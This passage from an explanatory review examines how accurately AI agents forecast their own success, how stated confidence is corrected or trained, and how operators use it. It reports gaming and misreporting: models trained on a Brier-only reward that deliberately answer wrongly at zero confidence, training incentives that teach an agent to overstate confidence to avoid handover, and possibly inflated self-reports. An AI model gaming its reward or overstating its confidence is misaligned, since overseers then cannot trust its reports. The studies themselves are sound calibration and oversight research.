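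The study also gives a reason to be wary of second opinions from other models. Before work on a task began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether it would succeed, but only 13% of those unanimous forecasts were right. With the bug-hunting prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

### Paying for wrong forecasts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether experience and the prospect of a loss make forecasts more realistic. They first asked each model to estimate its chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. They warned in the prompt that failing after a confident forecast would be a very serious mistake. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested was still overconfident, although most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they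 were to succeed. Each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the last, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

In a second experiment, the models were offered nine contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. Each contract was a Python task that paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would accept only the half it could solve and earn $0.50 per offer. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether its code had worked, and all earlier contracts stayed in the conversation.

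GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. They improved mainly by declining more often, since their ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones barely changed. A model can benefit from even a weak ranking of contracts, but only if it declines the lowest-ranked ones. Still, no model's average forecast of success fell to 50%, even though each could see its past failures.

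The third experiment tested ten model configurations on 499 software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others. For the Sonnet models, AUROC rose early in the runs because confidence rose quickly in those that would succeed. It later fell below its starting value as confidence gradually rose in the runs that would fail. A forecast that rises with every step can rank runs worse than the step number alone, as happened with the ALFWorld agents.

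Claude's confidence rose in Barkan and colleagues' runs and fell in those of Kaddour and colleagues. The two studies used different model versions and tasks, and they also differed in who made the forecast. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues gave a partial record to a fresh copy and told it to look for signs of confusion. An operator who wants to stop bad runs early would have to test both arrangements, because a result from one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

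### How different tools affect overconfidence

The tools an agent uses may also change its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares web search with a code interpreter, which runs short programs and returns their output or an error. It tests Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in three settings: without the tool, with the tool and instructions for using it, and after reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful attempts. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions it answered wrongly in all three settings, so lower is better.

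| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | With the tool | After training with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

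Searching raised agents' confidence in their wrong answers, and running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A faulty program often stops with an error message, while a search returns results whether or not they answer the question. The agent may treat the search itself as evidence that its answer is right.

This is plausible, but the model used search only for factual questions and code only for maths, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject. The code interpreter also lowered the untrained model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.4% to 48.6%, so the model may have become more overconfident overall even though its confidence in these particular errors dropped. Confidence in wrong answers is above 0.85 in every cell of the table.

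Better search results can reduce overconfidence simply by making more answers right. The trained search agent answered 34.8% of one set of factual questions correctly when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with an ECE of 0.610. With live web search, it got 76.2% right and its ECE fell to 0.213. If the agent was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence barely changed, from about 96% to 97%, despite the much better evidence.

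### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have since replaced all the commercial ones tested in these experiments, so the exact gaps are out of date, but later tests have also found overconfidence. King and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.58 when it rated finished business runs. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared small and frontier models on command-line tasks, collected their forecasts before they began work, and found every model overconfident. GLM-5.2 had the smallest gap, 13 percentage points on the easier of two benchmarks and 15 on the harder one. The small model Qwen3.5-9B had gaps of 38 and 41 points.

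The 13-point gap is much smaller than the gaps Kaddour and colleagues found, but the tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that newer models forecast better. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models are better calibrated but not consistently better at discrimination. Other findings rest only on old or small models, including that agents' predictions rank tasks better before the work, that their doubt during the work is uninformative, and that search and code have opposite effects.

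None of these studies asked the strongest models of late 2026 to forecast their own success. For those models, the testing company Artificial Analysis measures a related tendency, which is how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the test, whose first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A model can answer or decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the guessing rate, which it calls the hallucination rate, as

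guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10 wrong answers out of the 40 questions it didn't get right, or 25%. The table combines this page with two Artificial Analysis articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Effort is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

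| Model | Effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The rate for Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, can be estimated from its other scores. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67. So it got about 12% wrong, which is about 57% of the questions it did not get right. Because the scores are rounded, the true figure could be from about 51% to 63%.

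Most of a model's answers can be right even if its guessing rate is high. Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of all questions wrong and Gemini 4 Carbon about 5%, but Carbon got only 58% right. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer harms an operator more than about three times as much as a right one helps, and otherwise Fable 5.2 is. A model with little knowledge can also have a low guessing rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%.

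These figures are weak evidence of how well an agent forecasts the outcome of a task. The test covers recall of single facts and does not require probabilities, so a model that guesses often could still give each guess a suitably low confidence. Agents can also look facts up, and many of their failures aren't caused by a missing fact. But an agent needs some knowledge to know what to look up. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a model that reads "MCP" as "Multi Client Persistence" when the user means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. An agent that made this mistake would search for the wrong thing.

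A company's results on this test can change a lot between models. Gemini 3 Pro led the first version with a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on the current version, even though most models score lower on it because it leaves out questions that had become too easy. Gemini 3 Pro is also the model that gave the software repairs an average forecast of 99%. It is unknown whether its successors have improved as much at forecasting.

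### Why the forecasts are too high

Forecasts are inaccurate partly because they respond too little to task difficulty. On the harder benchmark in *Blind Spots*, every model lowered its forecast, but by 2 to 3 percentage points less than its success rate fell. An agent that always forecasts 75% looks well calibrated on tasks it completes three times out of four, but far too confident on SWE-bench Pro. Some of the difference between studies therefore reflects the choice of tasks. The weak response to difficulty doesn't explain why the forecasts start so high, but researchers have proposed several causes.

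**Training that rewards guessing.** If training gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for declining, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, which is more than declining earns. Xuan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Mehul Damani and colleagues, which found that such rewards encourage guessing and can worsen calibration. In Xuan and colleagues' own results, reinforcement learning raised the search agent's confidence in its wrong answers, which is consistent with this explanation, but lowered the maths agent's. Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 are both strong models, so the large differences between them suggest that a company's training choices matter, but Artificial Analysis's figures cannot show which choices.

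Language models are good at producing work that looks right, and a reviewer may judge it by its appearance. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, the forecast chance of success rose from 45% before the work to 82% once the model had the patch, but the patch failed. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, though this is an impression, not a measurement.

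This could explain why forecasts made after the work are worse at ranking runs, if they are. It can't be the main source of the overconfidence, because the forecasts were already 35 to 77 percentage points too high before any patch existed. Seeing the patch raised the average forecast by only 3 points for GPT and lowered it for the other two models.

Kaddour and colleagues also used 25 tasks to check whether models favour their own work. GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT did succeed more often, so a difference in quality could explain most of the gap.

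**Inflated self-reports.** A model might internally have a realistic estimate of its chance of success but report a higher one. Barkan and colleagues tested for this in the contract experiment by comparing each model's stated confidence with its decisions. The models nearly always accepted contracts above some threshold of stated confidence and declined those below it. Barkan and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects what guides the decisions, and that the decisions are roughly rational given that inflated confidence.

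The evidence for that is weaker than it seems. The models had to write the number and the decision in the same reply, number first, so the decision may simply have followed the text before it. The test of rationality is also very easy to pass. Barkan and colleagues worked out how much each model valued money, u(w), from the threshold p at which it was indifferent between accepting a contract and declining it. With current winnings of w dollars, this means

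p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

which rearranges to

u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p)/p] × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

The paper counts a model as rational if it always values a larger amount of money more than a smaller one. But the factor (1 − p)/p is positive for any p between 0 and 1, so the formula gives that result whatever the model does.

The thresholds have two possible explanations. With $1 to win and $1 to lose, someone who cares only about average profit should accept any contract with a better than even chance of success. Barkan and colleagues interpret higher thresholds as risk aversion. On that interpretation, a threshold of 0.8 would mean that each extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much to the model as the one before, which is extreme caution over such small sums. The same threshold would also fit a model that overstates its chance of success, reporting 0.8 when it decides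 as if the chance were 0.5. Asking for the estimate and the decision in separate conversations would keep one from influencing the other, and varying the payments would help show which explanation is right.

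## Correcting and training an agent's stated confidence

An operator can deal with an agent's overconfidence in two ways. One is to correct its stated confidence with a formula fitted to past outcomes, which works with any model. The other is to train the model to state its confidence more accurately. Training requires access to the model's weights, but it can also teach the model to distinguish likely successes from likely failures, which a simple correction can't do.

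### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

The usual corrections start by converting a confidence c into its log-odds, z = ln(c / (1 − c)). A confidence of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.9 has 2.20 and 0.1 has −2.20. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant T and converts the result back into a probability:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Suppose the airline's agent is right in only 70% of the cases where it states a confidence of 0.9. The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.20 and those of 0.7 are 0.85, so the airline needs T = 2.20 / 0.85 = 2.6. A stated 0.9 then becomes 0.7, and a stated 0.6 becomes 0.54. When the agent states many different values, the airline picks the T that makes the recorded outcomes most probable.

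Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a constant a and adds a constant b:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

The added constant can shift every confidence down or up. In the 100 refunds described at the start, the agent was right on 75% of the cases where it stated 0.9 and 50% of those where it stated 0.6. Temperature scaling cannot lower 0.6 to 0.5, but Platt scaling with a = 0.61 and b = −0.25 corrects both values.

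*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularized temperature scaling, using it to lower the ECE of one image classifier from 0.165 to 0.013. That classifier chose among 100 categories, so a high temperature could push its confidence down towards 1/100. A stated confidence has only two outcomes, right and wrong, so a high temperature pushes it towards 1/2 instead. If a model is right less than half the time but always states more than 0.5, its confidence stays above 0.5 after temperature scaling, and its ECE is therefore greater than 0.5 minus its accuracy.

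This limit often matters for weak models. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven small models on two multiple-choice tests. In eight of the 22 model-test combinations, temperature scaling came within about 3 percentage points of the limit. Gemma 3 1B, for example, answered 25.5% of school science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE to 0.262, whereas Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030.

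### Why a correction leaves the ranking unchanged

Temperature scaling always preserves the order of the confidences, and Platt scaling does so whenever a is positive. If one refund had a higher confidence than another before the correction, it still does afterwards, so the AUROC stays the same.

The airline's choices also stay the same. Accepting every refund with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 lets through the same refunds, with the same mistakes, as accepting every refund with a corrected confidence of at least 0.7. The correction only makes the threshold easier to set, because about 70% of decisions with a corrected confidence of 0.7 are right. In Shen's tests, Gemma 3 12B was right on 89.2% of the science questions, but its AUROC was 0.509. Its confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so no order-preserving correction could help an operator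 find its mistakes.

A correction can improve the ranking only if it changes the order. Platt scaling with a negative coefficient a reverses the order, which would turn an AUROC of 0.34 into 0.66, but the operator would have to trust the agent to keep ranking its cases backwards. Separate corrections for refunds and rebookings can also help, because a stated 0.9 might become 0.75 for a refund and 0.4 for a rebooking. A calibrator such as HTC can reorder cases because it uses many features of the run.

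### When a correction goes stale

Guo and colleagues assume that the cases used to fit a correction come from the same distribution as the cases it is later applied to. An airline breaks this assumption when it switches models, changes a tool or gives the agent a new kind of request.

Shen found that the same model can need very different corrections on different tests. Qwen2.5-7B needed a temperature of 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Those temperatures change a stated confidence of 0.9 to 0.91 on the science questions and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. Shen also used the science questions to choose confidence thresholds meant to keep errors below 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA. With uncorrected confidence, all five models exceeded that limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

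A correction that no longer matches the model or task can make calibration worse than leaving confidence uncorrected. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, fitted corrections to the token probabilities of models solving maths word problems. Applying a temperature fitted to Qwen3-4B raised the expected calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B on the same problems from 0.166 to about 0.82. Llama solved 82% of the problems, so this correction must have pushed its confidence almost to zero. Moving corrections between easy and hard problems gave mixed results. For Llama, a correction fitted on the easy set improved calibration on the hard set, but one fitted on the hard set worsened it on the easy set.

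Ma, Schell and colleagues found that refitting on 50 labelled answers was often enough for a large improvement, and that hard problems needed fewer because overconfident mistakes appeared sooner. But a success rate measured on 50 cases is still quite uncertain. If the agent succeeds 65% of the time, the standard error is almost 7 percentage points.

### A reward for accurate confidence

To train confidence with reinforcement learning, the developer can use a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, as the reward. Subtracting the Brier score from 1 makes higher values better, so the reward for a single case is 1 − (c − Y)². If the true probability of success is p, the expected reward is

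p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²]
= 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The reported confidence c affects only the last term, which is smallest when c = p. When the chance of success is 70%, a model that reports 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, and one that reports 0.9 earns 0.75.

Some other rewards look reasonable but encourage a model to overstate its confidence. If the reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between c and Y, the same model earns an average of 0.58 when it reports 0.7, but 0.70 when it reports 1.

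A proper scoring rule can still encourage wrong answers if the model also chooses the answer. A model that deliberately answers incorrectly and reports a confidence of 0 earns the full reward of 1, more than the 0.79 for an honest attempt. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in practice. Qwen2.5-3B solved 95.4% of one set of easy maths problems after training that rewarded only correctness, but 0.03% after training that rewarded only a good Brier score.

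### RLCR

Damani, Puri and colleagues solved this problem by adding a reward for being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) calls the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The reward is

Y − (c − Y)²

When the model reports its true probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's true probability.

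If the Brier part counts double, the expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative for any p between 0 and 0.5. The model then does better by giving up on hard questions and reporting a confidence of 0. When Tan and colleagues tried this weighting on a version of HotpotQA with missing information, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 21.0% to 9.6%.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes have reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level. The table compares it with the untrained model, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness, and a separate model trained to judge that model's answers.

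| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE on six other tests | AUROC on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR improved both the calibration and the ranking of answers, with almost no loss of accuracy. When the researchers trained on maths instead, the ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with ordinary training. The second model also had an ECE of 0.10, but it ranked the answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

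Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis. Changing the prompt therefore seems a weak substitute for training, as it was with GPT's bug-hunting reviews.

Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar tests, where an ECE of 0.21 is still too high for an operator to take the model's stated confidence at face value. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that confidence can bunch around a few values after this kind of training, and that first teaching the model to use the whole scale, from worked examples, reduces the problem.

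### Training every step on the outcome of the run

RLCR scores one answer at a time. Xuan and colleagues used a related reward to train agents that use tools, but it also scored confidence in the answer rather than a forecast made during the work. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to forecast at every step the outcome of the whole run.

After choosing each action, the agent states its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the run will succeed. When the run ends, its outcome becomes the label for every step, which avoids having to define a successful step. Each step scores 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence divided by 100 and Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. A step in a failed run therefore scores 0.19 if the agent reported 90 and 0.96 if it reported 20.

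Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs from ALFWorld and two other text environments, TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (online shopping). The table gives the AUROC for predicting success from confidence at a single step. The last two columns show how well step number and output length alone predict success, and how well the trained confidence predicts it after controlling for both.

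| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and length only | Trained confidence without their influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In two of the three environments, an operator could have predicted success better by counting the agent's steps and words than by using its confidence. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem with their step-number baseline. The trained confidence still contains some information of its own, since its AUROC stays above 0.6 after the adjustment. However, the WebShop result rests on only 18 to 23 successes.

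Part of the improvement also came from teaching the agent to write a confidence number at all. Hathidara counted a missing number as 0.5, and in one WebShop test the untrained agent wrote a valid number only 8% of the time. When only steps with a number were counted, the untrained agent's AUROC was already 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld.

The choice of reward hardly affected the ranking. On WebShop, six rewards gave an AUROC between 0.820 and 0.882, including the plain-distance reward that encourages exaggeration. These rewards may still differ in calibration.

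### What the live agent learned

Hathidara then trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld, using six attempts at each task and four versions of the reward. On 128 new tasks, the ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. The agent still completed about 20% of its tasks.

Much of this improvement came from learning that success is rare, as Hathidara points out. Failed runs last longer, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful runs. A constant confidence of about 5% at every step would also have had a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054. The first three steps are a better test, since about 20% of them belonged to successful runs. The trained agents' Brier scores on those steps were 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the roughly 0.16 that a constant confidence would get.

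Two versions of the reward also included a small bonus for staying away from 0 and 1, so reporting the true probability no longer gave the highest total reward. When the true probability is 0.057, a report of 0.18 maximizes that reward. Agents trained with these versions reported 0.16 on average and had an ECE of about 0.115, twice that of agents trained with the other two.

To find out what the agent had learned, Hathidara computed four AUROCs, each comparing a different set of steps.

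| Comparison | What it compares | What can raise the score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first three steps | Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run | Easy tasks, promising attempts or step position | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | The same steps, each scored by the average confidence for its task | Easy tasks | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
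| Within a task, first three steps | Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Promising attempts or step position | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| Within a task, same step number | Attempts at the same task that have reached the same step | Promising attempts | 0.633 | 0.607 to 0.685 |

The pooled score rose clearly in all four versions, but the scores within a task did not. This suggests the agent had mostly become better at recognizing hard tasks, rather than at noticing when an attempt was failing. It also recognized hard tasks sooner, as the pooled AUROC at the first step, before any feedback, rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700.

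An airline could use such a signal to hand over a difficult request before the agent changes anything. It would be less useful for stopping a refund that goes wrong halfway through. Even the benefit for choosing tasks is uncertain, because if the agent had attempted only the half of the tasks it was most confident about early on, it would have succeeded 36% of the time before training and 35% to 36% afterwards.

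The evidence within tasks is limited because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successful and failed attempts before and after training. In TextWorld, training raised within-task AUROC by 0.070 over the first three steps. But the trained agent's overall score there was 0.506, no better than guessing, and an agent rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format scored 0.517.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, improved from 0.697 to 0.729 on the pooled comparison, but the difference could be due to chance. Hathidara trained each live version only once. The method might work better on much stronger agents, but these experiments can't show that.

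### Whether trained confidence survives further training

Companies keep training their models, so an operator needs to know whether a model's stated confidence will stay accurate. None of these studies trained a model to report accurate confidence and then trained it for something else. Indirect evidence suggests that later training can easily undo the improvement.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training that rewards only correct answers, and so encourages guessing, raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model's overconfidence worsened even though its reasoning improved. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that training models to follow instructions also harms calibration.

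Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, can also make a model's stated confidence less reliable. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), fine-tuning worsened the Brier score of one model's stated confidence by 14.7 points. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that even one more pass through the training data could make confidence scores considerably less informative.

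The quality of an agent's confidence can also fluctuate while the calibration reward is still applied. In Hathidara's training on recorded ALFWorld runs, the AUROC, controlled for step number and length, was 0.634 after 100 training steps, fell to its pre-training value of 0.534 after 200, and was 0.633 after 300. A developer who stopped at 200 would have concluded that the agent had learned almost nothing beyond step position and length.

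Keeping the calibration reward during later training should help, but may not be enough if exaggeration increases other rewards. Suppose an airline hands over every refund with a confidence below 0.8, and the agent earns 1 point for each refund it completes correctly and nothing for a handover. If the agent has a 70% chance of success, reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 earns it 0.7 more points on average and lowers the Brier part of its reward by only 0.01. Training would therefore teach it to exaggerate.

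The reward also depends on correct labels. If the automatic check counts every accepted cancellation as a success, the agent will learn to be confident in refunds that break the policy. Its confidence would look well calibrated in any test that used the same check. An operator therefore has to retest calibration against independently checked outcomes and refit any correction after every model update.

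## Reporting confidence to operators and how people use it

Suppose the airline has corrected its agent's confidence, and the employee who reviews refunds sees "87%" beside a proposed cancellation. She still can't tell whether the number is the chance that the policy permits the refund, that the cancellation tool will work, or that the whole task will succeed. These chances can be very different because the tool accepts refunds that the policy forbids. A call might have a 99% chance of going through when the refund has only a 20% chance of being permitted.

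### What a confidence report should contain

A usable confidence report states what event the number refers to and when in the run the model made the estimate. It also includes the evidence, anything the agent didn't check, and how often past decisions at the same confidence level were right. The table shows an invented report for the refund agent.

| Field | Report on the refund | What a bare "87%" leaves open |
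|---|---|---|
| Event | The policy permits this refund | Permission, a working tool call or success of the whole task |
| Time | After the reservation lookup, before the cancellation call | Whether the agent had seen the reservation |
| Confidence | 0.87, from a second model that read the record | Where the number came from |
| Evidence | The reservation includes insurance (step 3); the customer wrote that her doctor told her not to fly (step 2) | Which facts support the number |
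| Unchecked | Whether the insurance covers every passenger on the reservation | What could still change the answer |
| Past success rate | Auditors found that 197 of the last 240 refunds reported at 0.85 to 0.90 were correct, or 82% | Whether the number matches experience |

Once the employee knows that 0.87 is the probability that the policy permits the refund, they can work out the chance that the whole task succeeds. The task succeeds only if the policy permits the refund, so that chance can't be higher than 0.87. If everything else goes right in 95% of permitted refunds, it is 0.87 × 0.95, or about 0.83.

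The past success rate should come from estimates made at the same point in a run, because agents can be underconfident early in a task and overconfident later. Operators should also see how many cases the rate is based on. If the rate is 82% over 240 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 86%, so a confidence estimate of 0.87 is probably a little high. With 20 cases, the interval would extend about 17 percentage points either way.

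### Numbers, words, claims and questions

The report's main message can take several forms, and the best one depends on who or what receives it.

| Format | Example | For a person | For another program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.87 that the policy permits the refund | Precise, but hard to judge without the past success rate | Usually best, because software can compare it with a threshold |
| Verbal band | "Likely (80% to 90%)" | Quick to read | Discards differences within the band |
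| Uncertain claims | "Unconfirmed: the insurance covers every passenger" | Directs the check to the weak point | Useful if each claim has a fixed field and its own number |
| Request for a missing fact | "Whom does the insurance cover?" | Best when one answer would settle the case | Useful if the program can look up the answer |

People can interpret probability words differently unless the airline defines them. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people agree more on what "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" mean. But they tend to read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common, so it helps to print the probability range beside the word.

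Language models can have a similar problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* describes earlier work in which models assigned a higher probability to the same expression when they believed the statement it was attached to. If one agent tells another that a refund is "probably permitted", the second agent might read "probably" as a higher probability if it already believes the refund is permitted. Numbers don't seem to be harder than words for models to produce. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), a version trained to give numbers reflected its uncertainty slightly more faithfully than two versions trained to use words.

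A list of claims can save reviewers time but also make them too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the finished work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. They built a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marks each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and links it to the relevant steps. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each judged four results with the ordinary record and four with the new display. Half of the results were wrong.

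Twelve participants judged 35 of 48 results correctly with the ordinary record and 37 of 48 with the new display. The difference is small, but the study had too few participants to rule out a real effect on accuracy in either direction. When they spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. But when they accepted a wrong result, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The display's marks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement got a green check mark even when the agent had wrongly concluded that it was met.

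In an earlier round, participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the process and 65% with a list of requirements, though the tasks were not evenly balanced between the two formats. A report on a refund should probably begin with the conditions for a correct refund rather than a summary of the agent's steps.

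### What people infer from a model's answer

If the airline doesn't display a number, the employee will judge the agent's confidence from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) tested how well this works. 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each was right, without seeing the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

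Those probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60 and generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes that readers didn't get from the explanations.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. People's confidence followed the words, but it also rose with length. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's probability. For these, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a system that always matched its words to its confidence, so this result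 is a simulation of matched wording.

Hedging every answer is no substitute for wording that matches the system's confidence in each one. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews a study in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without improving accuracy. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) also summarizes *I'm Not Sure, But…*, a 404-person experiment in which "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but".

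### Whether confidence improves joint decisions

Changing how people rely on an AI may not improve their decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

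That last result is weak evidence against displaying confidence, because it comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways, and it doesn't separate accurate confidence numbers from misleading ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination's relative performance depended much more on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

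One group of experiments used the same design for three tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. When identifying birds in images, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When identifying fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at recognizing when the AI is wrong.

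Passing low-confidence refunds to employees therefore helps the airline only if they decide those refunds better than the agent does. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, displayed confidence failed to improve decisions because people also struggled with the cases the AI was unsure about. Steyvers and colleagues found the same problem. When their participants rejected a model's multiple-choice answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions.

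Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of displaying uncertainty. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and the others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting on uncertain words.

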